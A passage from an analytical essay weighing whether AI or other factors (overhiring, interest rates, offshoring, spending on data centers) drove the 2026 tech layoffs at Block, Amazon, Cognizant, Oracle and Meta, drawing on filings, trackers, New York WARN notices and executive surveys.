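Tech companies were laying people off on this scale before AI could do much of their employees' work. In 2023, when AI coding tools mostly suggested a few lines at a time, layoffs averaged 107,500 a quarter by RationalFX's estimate, well above the 78,557 of early 2026. Someone who thinks AI is a scapegoat can therefore accept that the tools have improved enormously and still argue that employers had enough other reasons to make most of these cuts.

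Hodjat, Cognizant's chief AI officer, told Nikkei that AI sometimes gets the blame "when a company hired too many, or they want to resize", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Hodjat named no companies and didn't estimate how often this happens. In February Hodjat had also dismissed fears for Cognizant's industry, according to The Star's *Threat to large IT firms 'overblown', Cognizant's AI chief says* (2026).

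The most quoted remark came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. At a summit in India in February, he said there was "some AI washing", with companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs", Fortune (2026) reported. He didn't know what share of the layoffs each explained. His full remark would be true whether AI washing explained 10% or 90% of AI-linked layoffs, so it supports the scapegoat view less than its first half suggests.

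In April, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, called blaming AI "the lazy way out" for some chief executives, according to Business Today (2026). CXM's *Marc Benioff Accuses CEOs of Using AI as a Scapegoat* lists overstretched finances, commitments to data centers, and poor planning as the causes Benioff thought more likely.

Benioff had earlier credited AI for cuts at Salesforce, saying on a podcast in 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. RationalFX tagged these 4,000 layoffs as AI-linked that September. Two months before, Benioff had written that AI agents, managed by people, were resolving 85% of customer service queries, and that Salesforce had moved thousands of employees to other jobs (Fortune, 2025). Some of the 4,000 may therefore have changed jobs within the company.

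The two positions don't strictly conflict, because Benioff also said in April that it was a mistake to treat all companies alike. AI could have replaced support staff at Salesforce while other companies used it as an excuse for layoffs. But Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so Benioff had a commercial reason to attribute the company's cuts to AI.

### Overhiring, interest rates and offshoring

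The usual rival explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Amazon's workforce doubled in those years, according to Fortune (2025), although most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery. Amazon then cut 27,000 jobs in 2023. Salesforce laid off about 8,000 people in January of that year, as Lev-Ram recounted in *Marc Benioff says he can juggle empathy, cost cuts, and layoffs* (2023).

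Block is a good test of this explanation because Dorsey blamed AI for the company's cuts, and its annual reports show how quickly it had grown.

| Date | Block's employees |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 3,835 |
| End of 2020 | 5,477 |
| End of 2021 | 8,521 |
| End of 2022 | 12,428 |
| End of 2023 | 12,985 |
| End of 2024 | 11,372 |
| End of 2025 | over 10,000 |
| After the cuts announced in February 2026 | just under 6,000 |

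The share of Block's 4,000 job cuts that overhiring explains depends on how fast the company would otherwise have grown. Its headcount rose by about 15% in 2019. At that rate it would have had about 8,900 employees by the end of 2025, about 1,100 fewer than it actually had, so overhiring would explain a little more than a quarter of the cuts. At 10% a year it would have had about 6,800, and overhiring would explain 80%. The cuts left Block 12% below the headcount it would have reached at 10% growth, and 32% below the headcount at 15%.

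Headcount alone is an imperfect measure of overhiring. Some of the people Block added in 2022 came from its acquisition of the payments company Afterpay early that year. Ahuja's figures for gross profit per employee also make it hard to call Block overstaffed by its own 2019 standard. Still, its headcount had been falling for two years before Dorsey gave AI as the reason for cutting thousands more jobs. This suggests to me that overhiring explains a substantial part of the cut, but probably not all of it.

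Overhiring is also a weaker explanation in 2026 than it was in 2023. If a company loses 10% of its staff a year to resignation and retirement and replaces nobody, it shrinks by a third in four years. Most companies that hired too many people in 2021 could have solved the problem by 2026 without layoffs. Those that were still overstaffed must have kept hiring, or decided later that they needed fewer people than they had thought.

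Interest rates have the same timing problem. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5.25% in July 2023. This made it expensive to fund years of losses in the hope of later profits, and many tech companies cut staff. By the end of 2025, however, the rate had fallen to between 3.5% and 3.75%. Borrowing still cost much more than in 2021, but a falling rate can't easily explain why layoffs rose in early 2026.

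Offshoring offers large savings at any interest rate. Indian press estimates of Cognizant's severance costs assume an average salary of 1.5 million rupees in India, roughly $16,000, and $100,000 in the United States. At those salaries, an employer that moved a job from the United States to India would save about five-sixths of the salary. But offshoring doesn't explain Oracle's cut, the largest of the quarter, very well, because the company reportedly dismissed about 12,000 people in India.

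### Amazon's 16,000 cuts

Amazon is the best case for the view that a tech company can make very large cuts without AI replacing anyone. Its 16,000 job cuts in January 2026 completed a restructuring that had begun with 14,000 in October 2025. Beth Galetti, the senior vice president who announced both rounds, told staff in a January memo that many teams had finished their changes in October and others were only now finishing (Amazon, 2026). Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) reported that managers could choose to cut in October or wait until the new year.

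The two rounds should therefore have much the same explanation. But RationalFX counted the October cuts as AI-linked and left out almost all of the January ones. One of those decisions was wrong, unless the teams that waited had quite different reasons for their cuts.

In the January memo, Galetti said the aims were "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told investors much the same in October. He said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven", though he added "not right now at least", and gave culture as the reason, as quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon CEO says recent mass layoffs were due to "culture"*. He argued that a company that grows quickly for several years ends up with more people and more layers of management, and that the people doing the work lose control of decisions they should be making (Fortune, 2025). An Amazon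 spokesperson also said AI wasn't the reason for the vast majority of the October cuts, according to The Daily Beast.

Jassy was complaining about layers of management well before these cuts. In September 2024 he asked Amazon's main divisions to increase the number of employees per manager by at least 15% within about six months. But meeting that target wouldn't take many layoffs. In a division with 100 managers and 700 other employees, the ratio would have to rise from 7 to about 8, which means losing 13 managers, or 1.6% of the division. Amazon cut 30,000 of roughly 350,000 corporate jobs, or 8.6%, so it must have gone far beyond the 2024 target or dismissed many people who weren't managers.

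Amazon's statements on AI are also mixed. Hallam (2026) noted in *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* that Jassy told staff in June 2025 that greater use of AI would reduce the corporate workforce. In her October message, Galetti called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said that Amazon needed to be leaner to keep up. Verdict (2025) argued that AI led to the cuts in another way, because Amazon needed a healthy cash flow to pay for data centers.

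The message about being leaner is compatible with Jassy's denial. A company can remove layers of management to move faster in a market that AI is changing, even if no AI system does the managers' work. A chief executive who expects to need fewer corporate staff in a few years also has less reason to keep people whose jobs are already in doubt. Some of the 30,000 cuts may have been made in anticipation of what AI will do, but there is little evidence that AI had already replaced many of the workers.

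IBTimes UK's *Employees Speak Out* reports that N. Lee Plumb, Amazon's head of "AI enablement", lost that job in January despite being among the heaviest users of the company's AI coding tool. This fits the view that AI is a scapegoat, because it gives reason to doubt that Amazon was keeping the people who used AI most and dismissing the rest. But Plumb's case is weak evidence about the other 15,999 jobs, since a team whose members all use such a tool may need fewer people.

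Amazon doesn't fit the definition of AI washing, because it denied that AI was the reason for its layoffs. The trackers and the press attributed them to AI. The same is true of TCS, which later denied that its 12,000 cuts were AI-related. Amazon sells AI services and could have used the layoffs to advertise them, which makes its denial somewhat more credible. But it also had remaining staff to reassure, and it gave no figures that would let an outsider check its claim.

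Amazon's denial doesn't lower the 47.9% figure, since RationalFX had left nearly all of the January cuts out of its AI count. An argument that the percentage is too high has to be based on companies that did cite AI, such as Block and WiseTech, or on Oracle, where the dispute is about spending on data centers.

### Employers that rehired

When an employer attributes a cut to AI and then refills the job, it's fair to conclude that AI couldn't do the work, at least not yet. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff's union said calls were rising, and in August the bank admitted it had been wrong to treat the jobs as unnecessary and offered to let the employees stay.

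Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a better-known but less clear case. In 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. But Klarna had shrunk mainly by not replacing employees who left, so few of the new hires were filling the jobs of people it had laid off.

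These cases show that some employers cut too early, but not how many. In 2025 the workforce data company Visier looked at 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of those laid off later returned to the same employer. If that rate applied to RationalFX's 37,638 AI-linked layoffs, about 2,000 people would return to their former employers. But Visier's figure covers layoffs for every reason and doesn't count jobs that employers refilled with someone else.

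In its forecast for 2026, the research firm Forrester made a much larger claim, that employers would quietly refill half of the jobs they had cut because of AI, either offshore or at much lower pay. This is difficult to check because an employer can refill a job under another title, in another country, or through a contractor such as Cognizant, and none of these would show up as a rehire.

Rehiring better fits a company that cut jobs because it wrongly expected AI to do the work than one that used AI as an excuse, though it is sometimes cited as proof of AI washing. A company that had hired too many people wouldn't need to replace the ones it dismissed. If the jobs stay empty, either AI is doing the work or nobody needed it done, and the lack of rehiring doesn't show which.

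### Cognizant's Project Leap

Hodjat told Nikkei that Cognizant didn't expect to lay off staff and would train them to use AI. About three weeks later, on April 29, Cognizant announced a restructuring program called Project Leap. Press reports soon put the job losses at up to 15,000.

Cognizant confirmed the program and its budget but not that number. In its first-quarter results, Cognizant (2026) expected to spend $230 million to $320 million on it, including $200 million to $270 million on severance and other personnel costs, and to save $200 million to $300 million in 2026. It had 357,600 employees at the end of March.

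The 15,000 figure is the top of a range that journalists estimated from Cognizant's severance budget. Outlook Business' *Cognizant Plans to Cut Up to 15,000 Jobs* explains the calculation, which the Indian news site Moneycontrol published. It assumes six months' pay per person dismissed, or about $8,000 in India and $50,000 in the United States, and other assumptions give very different results.

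| Assumption | Jobs cut |
|---|---|
| $100 million of severance per 10,000 employees, an industry rule of thumb | 20,000 to 27,000 |
| Moneycontrol's mix of Indian and American salaries | 12,000 to 15,000 |
| $50,000 for every employee | 4,000 to 5,400 |

The rule of thumb comes from *Cognizant plans AI-led restructuring, to spend up to $320 million* (Das, 2026). Business Today (2026) relayed another newspaper's estimate of just over 4,000 jobs, which would make sense only if most of the dismissed workers were expensive. More than 70% of Cognizant's employees work from India, so the figures in the middle of the table look more plausible, but the number of jobs can't be determined from the budget alone.

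TradingPlatforms' July count included 15,000 AI-linked layoffs at Cognizant, one-sixth of all the AI-linked layoffs it counted. But Cognizant had recorded only $56 million of employee separation costs by the end of June, according to its second-quarter filing (Cognizant, 2026). At Moneycontrol's estimated average of about $17,000 a person, that would cover about 3,200 people. Cognizant's headcount had fallen by just 900 since March, though this is a poor measure of dismissals because the company was also hiring and had bought another IT services firm, Astreya, in June.

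Cognizant gave several reasons for Project Leap. It wanted money for AI investments, a "properly sized" workforce with different skills, and greater productivity through "AI-led efficiencies". CRN's *Cognizant Sets Aside $270 Million For Layoffs In ‘Project Leap’* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, described the aim as a workforce with more junior staff and fewer levels above them. Cognizant also planned to hire more than 20,000 graduates in 2026, so the layoffs look more like replacing expensive employees with cheaper ones than like AI doing the work of 15,000 people.

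Some outlets left out these distinctions. A machine-written entry in the OECD's *Cognizant Layoffs Driven by AI Automation Impact Thousands in India* (2026) called the layoffs "a direct consequence of AI-driven automation". Cognizant also had money for AI. It spent $1.6 billion buying back shares in the first half of the year, at least five times what it expected Project Leap to save in 2026.

Hodjat was thus wrong about layoffs at Cognizant but right that it would hire more junior staff. Kumar remained publicly optimistic after the announcement. He told a conference in June that there had been "a little bit of fearmongering" about jobs and that AI would create more of them, according to Fortune (2026).

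### Whether the productivity gains arrived

Hodjat also forecast that companies would need another six months to a year to see real productivity gains from AI, which can be tested from October 2026 to April 2027. Cognizant's own results in late October were the first evidence from that period. Kumar said that revenue per employee, excluding trainees, had risen by over 3% and adjusted operating income per employee by more than 5% (Gandharv, 2026, *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*). More than half of the company's software development now used AI.

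In *Cognizant Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, Yang (2026) credited AI with these gains. Because Cognizant is so large, a 3% gain would let it earn the same revenue with about 10,000 fewer people.

But some of the 3% gain may not come from AI. Reselling other companies' products, which takes little labor, added about 1.7 percentage points to Cognizant's revenue growth in the second quarter. If it added as much in the third quarter, it would account for more than half of the gain. Leaving trainees out of the calculation also raises the figure in a year when the company is hiring thousands of graduates.

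Hodjat's timing looks about right for Cognizant, which saw a modest gain after six months, though its cause is in some doubt. His forecast was too slow for Block, whose engineers were already making more than 2.5 times as many code changes in April as in January. Companies that write their own software seem to have benefited sooner than Hodjat expected, so his forecast is a poor reason to dismiss every AI-linked layoff from the first quarter as premature.

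## The view that spending on AI costs the jobs

Data centers cost a lot, and payroll is one of the few large expenses a company can cut within weeks. On this view, AI can cause layoffs without doing any of the laid-off employees' work, because the company would have kept them if it hadn't been buying chips.

Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, put this view most briefly in the firm's report on April. Regardless of whether individual jobs were being replaced by AI, he said, "the money for those roles is" (quoted by Blumenfeld). CBS News (2026) added that some tech companies described their own cuts this way. Challenger treats this view as compatible with the view that AI is replacing workers. A month earlier, he said that AI could replace coding work at tech companies, and that it was leading to job losses in other industries even though it couldn't fully do those jobs (reproduced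 in Awesome Capital, 2026).

Oracle is the most important case, since it accounts for about two-thirds of the layoffs that RationalFX linked to AI. It is also one of the better documented cases, because its annual report gives its headcount and its data center spending.

### How many people Oracle dismissed

Oracle began sending termination emails on March 31. CNBC reported thousands of layoffs, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push* (2026). The Next Web reported that employees on Reddit and the professional forum Blind described teams losing at least 30% of their members. A spokesperson declined to comment, according to The Washington Times (2026).

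Oracle gave no total, so others estimated it. Newser's *Oracle Has 'Difficult News' for Thousands of Employees* (2026) mentions an employee who gave the BBC an estimate based on the drop in active staff accounts. Engadget later wrote that press reports ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 job cuts. TD Cowen had earlier estimated 20,000 to 30,000, though the technology analysts at Constellation Research wrote that Oracle "has cut" that many jobs.

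Oracle still hadn't published its number of layoffs when it filed its annual report in June, but the report did give its headcount. The table compares Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026) with the previous year's report, Oracle (2025).

| Employees | May 31, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 162,000 | 141,000 | −21,000 (−13%) |
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 (−16%) |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 (−12%) |
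| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 (−14%) |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 (−19%) |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 (−8%) |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 (−10%) |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 (−8%) |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |

The United States accounts for 43% of the fall. If it also had 43% of the 25,254 layoffs in RationalFX's count, the American share of the 78,557 would be about 57%, toward the lower end of the 55% to 63% estimated earlier. The table also gives some reason to doubt the reported 12,000 dismissals in India, because that number would equal the whole decline outside the United States. For both figures to be right, Oracle would have had to hire about as many people in its other foreign offices as left them.

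The 21,000 is a net change over a year, so it neither confirms nor refutes a count of layoffs in one quarter. Engadget treated it as the number of people who had lost their jobs. If 12,000 people (about 8% of the workforce) resigned or retired during the year, Oracle could have finished with 141,000 by laying off 28,000 (RationalFX's 25,254 plus about 3,000 in the late summer of 2025) and hiring 19,000, or by laying off 13,000 and hiring 4,000.

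Hiring 19,000 people seems like a lot for a company that was cutting so deeply, and Ford (2026) reported in Bloomberg in March that Oracle's cloud unit had a hiring freeze. The figure of 25,254 is therefore probably somewhat too high, though the filing doesn't rule it out. In countries where employers have to consult staff or give long notice, some of the people dismissed in March may also have still been on the payroll on May 31.

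Oracle's severance costs don't settle how many people it dismissed either. By the end of February, the company had recorded $982 million in restructuring expenses, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026). The total for the fiscal year was $1.80 billion, which leaves about $820 million for March to May. That is $33,000 a person if Oracle dismissed 25,000 people and $82,000 if it dismissed 10,000. Both amounts are believable for layoffs spread between India and the United States.

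These expenses do show that the restructuring started long before March 31. Oracle recorded more than half of the year's cost in the first nine months, including $402 million between June and August 2025. Part of the fall of 21,000 must date from those earlier rounds. (The press usually gave the year's cost as $1.84 billion in severance and other exit costs, as in GDN Online's *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption* (2026). That amount includes $59 million of other operating expenses.)

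### Whether the cuts were "entirely AI-driven"

Oracle's 2026 annual report contradicts RationalFX's label for the company's layoffs. In both its 2025 and 2026 reports, Oracle attributes workforce changes to new management, product changes, performance issues, changes in strategy, acquisitions and other considerations. In 2026 it added that adopting AI across its operations has resulted, "and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

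Companies usually use risk factors to describe what could go wrong, but in the new sentence Oracle wrote that the reductions had already happened, which makes it a stronger statement. Oracle also named AI adoption as one of the means of carrying out its restructuring plan. It didn't say how many jobs this involved, so the filing is consistent with anything from a few hundred jobs to most of the cuts.

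Oracle had made a more specific claim in its March earnings release, three weeks before the emails. Oracle (2026) said that AI models for writing code had become so efficient that it was reorganizing its product developers into smaller groups, and could build more software "in less time with fewer people". This says that AI is replacing workers, or nearly so. But research and development accounts for only a third of the fall in headcount. Even if AI took over the work of all 7,000 people cut there, the other 14,000 cuts would need a different explanation. Sales and marketing also shrank by a larger percentage than research and development.

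Oracle's executives also had a reason to make the claim, because investors were worried that startups using AI to write code would undercut established software companies. CRN reported that the executives spent part of that day's earnings call arguing that Oracle would be the disruptor.

Oracle also doesn't say in the filing that it dismissed people to pay for data centers. It comes closest in saying that most of the restructuring was meant to support its emphasis on cloud products, and that investments, including in cloud infrastructure, offset some of the savings. The evidence for reallocation at Oracle therefore comes mainly from its finances and from reporters' sources. Ford wrote that the planned cuts were part of an effort to manage cash during the data center expansion, and that some would fall on jobs Oracle expected to need less because of AI. If that is right, Oracle was making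 both reallocation and anticipatory cuts.

Constellation Research thought that Oracle was "clearly choosing GPUs over people" (GPUs are the chips that run AI models). But it also suggested that Oracle was returning to a normal size after buying the health records company Cerner, which would have little to do with AI. Oracle's annual reports give this explanation some support. They show about 143,000 employees in May 2022, just before the purchase, and 164,000 a year later, so the 2026 cuts brought Oracle back almost exactly to its earlier size. The timing fits less well, because Oracle kept most of those extra people for three years and then cut deeply in the year its capital expenditure more than doubled.

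### What the layoffs saved

The usual figure for Oracle's savings, $8 billion to $10 billion a year, comes from the same TD Cowen note as the range of 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. Oracle has never confirmed the figure. Capacity (2026) reported that the bank also suggested selling Cerner.

It isn't clear that TD Cowen's estimate was a yearly amount. In February, Capacity described it as $8 billion to $10 billion in free cash flow, without giving a period. By September, Stanciuc (2026) was calling it "annual payroll savings" in *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*.

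TD Cowen's estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion from cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs looks too high for a yearly saving. It works out at $400,000 a job at the low end and $333,000 at the high end. Oracle spent $10.3 billion on research and development in the fiscal year, including stock awards, and employed an average of about 46,500 people in that part of the company. That is roughly $221,000 a person, even if none of the money went on equipment. The equivalent in the services business is about $119,000, without stock awards. At those rates, cutting 25,000 jobs would save between $3 billion and $5.5 billion a year. TD Cowen may have assumed that Oracle would dismiss unusually expensive people, or may have added up more than one year.

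By comparison, Oracle's capital expenditure was $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, up from $21.2 billion. Its operations generated $32.0 billion in cash over the same year, so its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion.

| Yearly saving | Source of the estimate | Share of capital expenditure | Share of the cash shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.0 billion | 25,000 jobs at the services cost | 5% | 13% |
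| $5.5 billion | 25,000 jobs at the research cost | 10% | 23% |
| $8 billion | TD Cowen, low | 14% | 34% |
| $10 billion | TD Cowen, high | 18% | 42% |

Employees dismissed on March 31 were gone for only the last two months of that fiscal year, and Oracle had to pay severance, so the minus $23.7 billion includes almost none of the savings from the layoffs. The first full year of savings is fiscal 2027, when Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion, according to Stanciuc. Even TD Cowen's high estimate of the savings is only about 11% of that spending.

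Oracle had a financial motive to cut jobs, because it was spending far more than it earned and having fewer employees would narrow the gap by a useful amount. That doesn't prove the motive caused the layoffs. Oracle would have had good reason to cut those jobs even with a cash surplus if AI tools had made 7,000 developers unnecessary, or if it had kept too many people after buying Cerner.

### Meta

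Meta is a second case, and in one way a clearer one, because the company itself connected its largest cut with its spending.

Most of Meta's first-quarter layoffs had another purpose. About 1,500 of the 2,200 in RationalFX's count were at Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual reality headsets. Meta was moving investment from the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds, to wearable devices such as its AI glasses. It was reallocating money, but mostly from one consumer product to another.

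In April Meta announced it would cut 10% of its staff, about 8,000 people. It told employees that the cut would help offset its other investments, by far the largest of which was AI. These layoffs came after RationalFX's count closed, so they are not part of the 78,557 or the 47.9%. They are still relevant because Meta itself linked the cut to its spending, whereas Oracle gave no such explanation and readers have to infer its motive from a cash flow statement.

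The savings at Meta are even smaller relative to the investment. In January the company forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. If each of the 8,000 employees cost $500,000 a year, which is probably an overestimate, Meta would save $4 billion, or about 3% of that spending.

### Are the savings too small to matter?

Someone who doubts the reallocation view can point to these percentages. If dismissing 25,000 people pays for at most a tenth of a year's construction, it's hard to see the construction as the reason for dismissing them. Oracle would have needed to find at least 90% of the money elsewhere, and could presumably have found the rest there too.

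But this compares a yearly saving with the full price of assets that last several years. A company deducts the price of a server from its profit gradually, as depreciation over the server's expected life, which is six years in Oracle's case. In fiscal 2026, Oracle's depreciation on property and equipment rose from $3.9 billion to $7.6 billion and its interest expense rose from $3.6 billion to $4.6 billion, adding $4.7 billion in yearly costs. A payroll saving of $3 billion to $5.5 billion would offset most or all of that increase.

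Oracle also issued $43 billion of notes during the year at an average interest rate of about 5.6%, or roughly $2.4 billion a year in interest. Even the lowest estimate of the payroll saving would cover that. The saving is too small to pay for the data centers, but it can cover the interest on much of the debt that funds them and stop profits from falling while Oracle waits for the new buildings to earn money. I think this answers the objection about size quite well, though depreciation will keep rising as Oracle builds more, and the company can't keep dismissing people at the same rate.

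A stronger objection is that profitable companies don't need to cut staff to raise money. Oracle reported net income of $17.1 billion, although $2.7 billion of its pretax income was a one-time gain from selling its stake in the chip designer Ampere. It ended the year with $31.9 billion in cash and marketable securities. It hadn't drawn on a new $10 billion credit line or sold any shares under a program that allowed it to sell up to $20 billion of stock. In March, it had told investors that its newest large AI contracts shouldn't require extra fundraising, because the customers would pay in advance or bring their own chips.

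Oracle paid $5.8 billion in dividends, slightly more than the higher of the two savings estimates based on its own costs. It could have suspended the dividend and kept the employees, so it is too strong to say that Oracle had to cut jobs to build data centers.

Oracle was finding it harder to borrow, though. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Oracle's shares had lost about 20% since the start of the year and that investors were watching its heavy borrowing and negative free cash flow. According to Fox Business' *Oracle expected to slash thousands of jobs*, TD Cowen found that several US banks had scaled back lending for Oracle's data centers, and that both shareholders and lenders "have raised questions regarding Oracle's ability to finance this buildout".

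Oracle's annual report shows that its borrowing became more expensive, which fits what the bank described. Oracle paid 6.10% on 40-year notes in September 2025 and 6.85% on notes of the same length in February 2026, though some of that increase may reflect interest rates in general. Its total borrowings rose from $93 billion to $130 billion over the fiscal year, and it said it didn't expect to issue more bonds in 2026 beyond the $50 billion financing plan it had announced in February. After that, cutting costs was one of the few ways to raise cash without persuading a lender or diluting shareholders.

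This reply works less well for Meta, whose very profitable advertising business could more easily have paid for both its staff and its data centers. Meta's cut looks more like a decision to protect its profit margin. AI spending could still be the cause, in the sense that the margin would have been under less pressure without it, but the managers had more choice.

### What would count against this view

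Once a company has a large AI budget, anyone can describe any saving it makes as paying for AI, including cuts it would have made anyway to a failing product or a duplicated department. If the reallocation view is applied that loosely, almost every layoff at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta or Oracle would count as an AI layoff, and no evidence could contradict the view.

On a stricter version of this view, the company would have kept the jobs if it had spent less on AI. If so, layoffs should rise with AI spending, and they should hit departments where AI is of little use as well as those where it works well. The company should also keep hiring for the AI work it is funding.

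Oracle fits this view fairly well so far. Its capital expenditure in the quarter to the end of August was $28.5 billion, more than three times what it was a year earlier. On a Friday in September it added $700 million to its restructuring budget, bringing the total to about $2.8 billion, and it began another round of layoffs the following Monday. Hale (2026) reported in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* that the company was still hiring for AI and data center jobs.

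The September cuts covered engineering, customer support and several other functions, which is consistent with a general effort to save money. *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026), which draws on dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who had lost their jobs, reports that the cuts also reached Oracle's cloud infrastructure business. This counts slightly against the reallocation view, which holds that the money was going to that business. Perhaps Oracle was replacing some cloud staff with people who had different skills, or perhaps it was cutting everywhere it could.

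The size of that round is also unknown. Oracle's web page *A culture of caring and connection* lists "130,000+" employees as of September 21, which would be 11,000 fewer than in May if that number were exact. But the total is the sum of three regional minimums, so the real number could be well above 130,000.

Oracle's case can't show whether AI spending causes layoffs in general, because the company was unusual in how much it borrowed and how fast it built. A study linking AI investment to job-cut announcements across companies is a better test. Reallocation seems to me the best single explanation of Oracle's March layoffs, with AI coding tools and the aftermath of the Cerner purchase each explaining some of the rest. That is enough to tag the layoffs as AI-linked under a broad definition and keep them in the 47.9%.

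## Whether employers' stated reasons can be trusted

A tracker can usually tag a layoff as AI-linked only if the employer gave AI as a reason. But employers explain layoffs to several audiences and want different things from each. Investors may like to hear that AI lets a company manage with fewer people, while employees and politicians mostly don't.

The delivery company UPS gave two accounts of AI's role in its early 2024 layoffs, the largest in its history. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make them possible. For example, salespeople could use machine learning to put together proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected it with the layoffs, Fortune (2024) reported. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since software that lets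 salespeople do without a pricing expert's help is doing part of the expert's work.

Oracle also gave investors and employees different explanations. It said in its annual report that adopting AI had reduced its workforce, but in its termination emails it mentioned only a broader organizational change. It therefore helps to look at what employers say when they have little to gain from naming AI.

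### New York's layoff form

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file WARN notices to mark a checkbox if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. It asks those that mark the box to name the technology. New York was the first state to do this, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025).

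In almost a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* points out that the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI tools. Amazon's notices were consistent with Jassy's statement to investors that AI wasn't really behind its cuts.

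The zero is less surprising given the national figures for the same period. By Challenger's count, employers attributed about 5% of announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025. The same share of New York's 28,300 would be about 1,300 people. A few large companies usually account for most AI-linked cuts, so one state could have had very few that year by chance.

It's less clear what employers have reported since. In National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), published on May 18, lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote that no notice had yet blamed AI. But they gave the same number of companies as the winter count, so they may not have looked at newer notices. On December 3, Giella (2026) repeated in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no notice had cited AI, but only for the year after New York made the change. Block, Atlassian, Oracle and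 Meta all announced their big 2026 layoffs after January. The absence of notices citing AI is therefore well established only for the period before employers began naming AI much more often.

Even for that period, it is weak evidence that AI wasn't causing job losses. *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) identified employers' reluctance to admit AI job cuts as an obstacle before New York had changed the form. An employer that ticks the box creates an official record that a union or a journalist can quote, and gains nothing by doing so.

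Employers also have a legal reason to leave the box blank. New York changed its form but not the underlying law, so they can't be sure whether they have to answer, or whether AI must be the only cause or just one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". When Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the question in January 2025, the plan was to make employers that blamed AI give the affected workers access to training, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. A company that remembered this had another reason not to tick the box.

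An honest employer could also leave the box blank because of its wording. "Technological innovation or automation" describes replacement well but doesn't obviously cover reallocation or anticipatory cuts. If Oracle's layoffs were mostly reallocation, it could have left the box blank without lying.

The form also misses many layoffs. New York requires a notice only from employers with at least 50 full-time workers, and only if they lay off at least 250 in total, or at least 25 who make up a third of the staff at one site. In July 2026 a nurses' union blamed AI for 12 layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), but 12 layoffs are too few to require a notice. A tech company that dismisses thousands of people worldwide but only 20 in New York wouldn't have to file one either.

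Still, concealment probably isn't the whole explanation. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI in one of its August business surveys, and very few reported laying anyone off because of it. Those firms had much less reason to hide the truth than a company filling in a public notice. Some said they had scaled back hiring, and firms generally expected more AI-related layoffs, especially among workers with college degrees.

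### Surveys of executives

The largest confidential survey gave a similar result. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to nearly 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing business surveys run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

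Executives estimated how AI had changed employment at their firm over the past three years and how it would change it over the next three. They chose from five answers, ranging from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues counted increases or decreases of more than 5% as 7.5%, and smaller ones as 2.5%. The questions on productivity, measured as sales per employee, worked the same way.

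| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on employment so far | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| Average effect on employment so far | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | about zero |
| No effect on productivity so far | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −1.2% | −1.4% | smaller | smaller | −0.7% |
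| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +1.4% |

These answers deserve more trust than press releases. The US and UK surveys don't pay respondents, and their organizers check who the respondents are, so the answers aren't strictly anonymous. But the published results are averages, so no executive could impress shareholders or alarm employees by answering. The executives on these panels have also predicted their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead fairly well.

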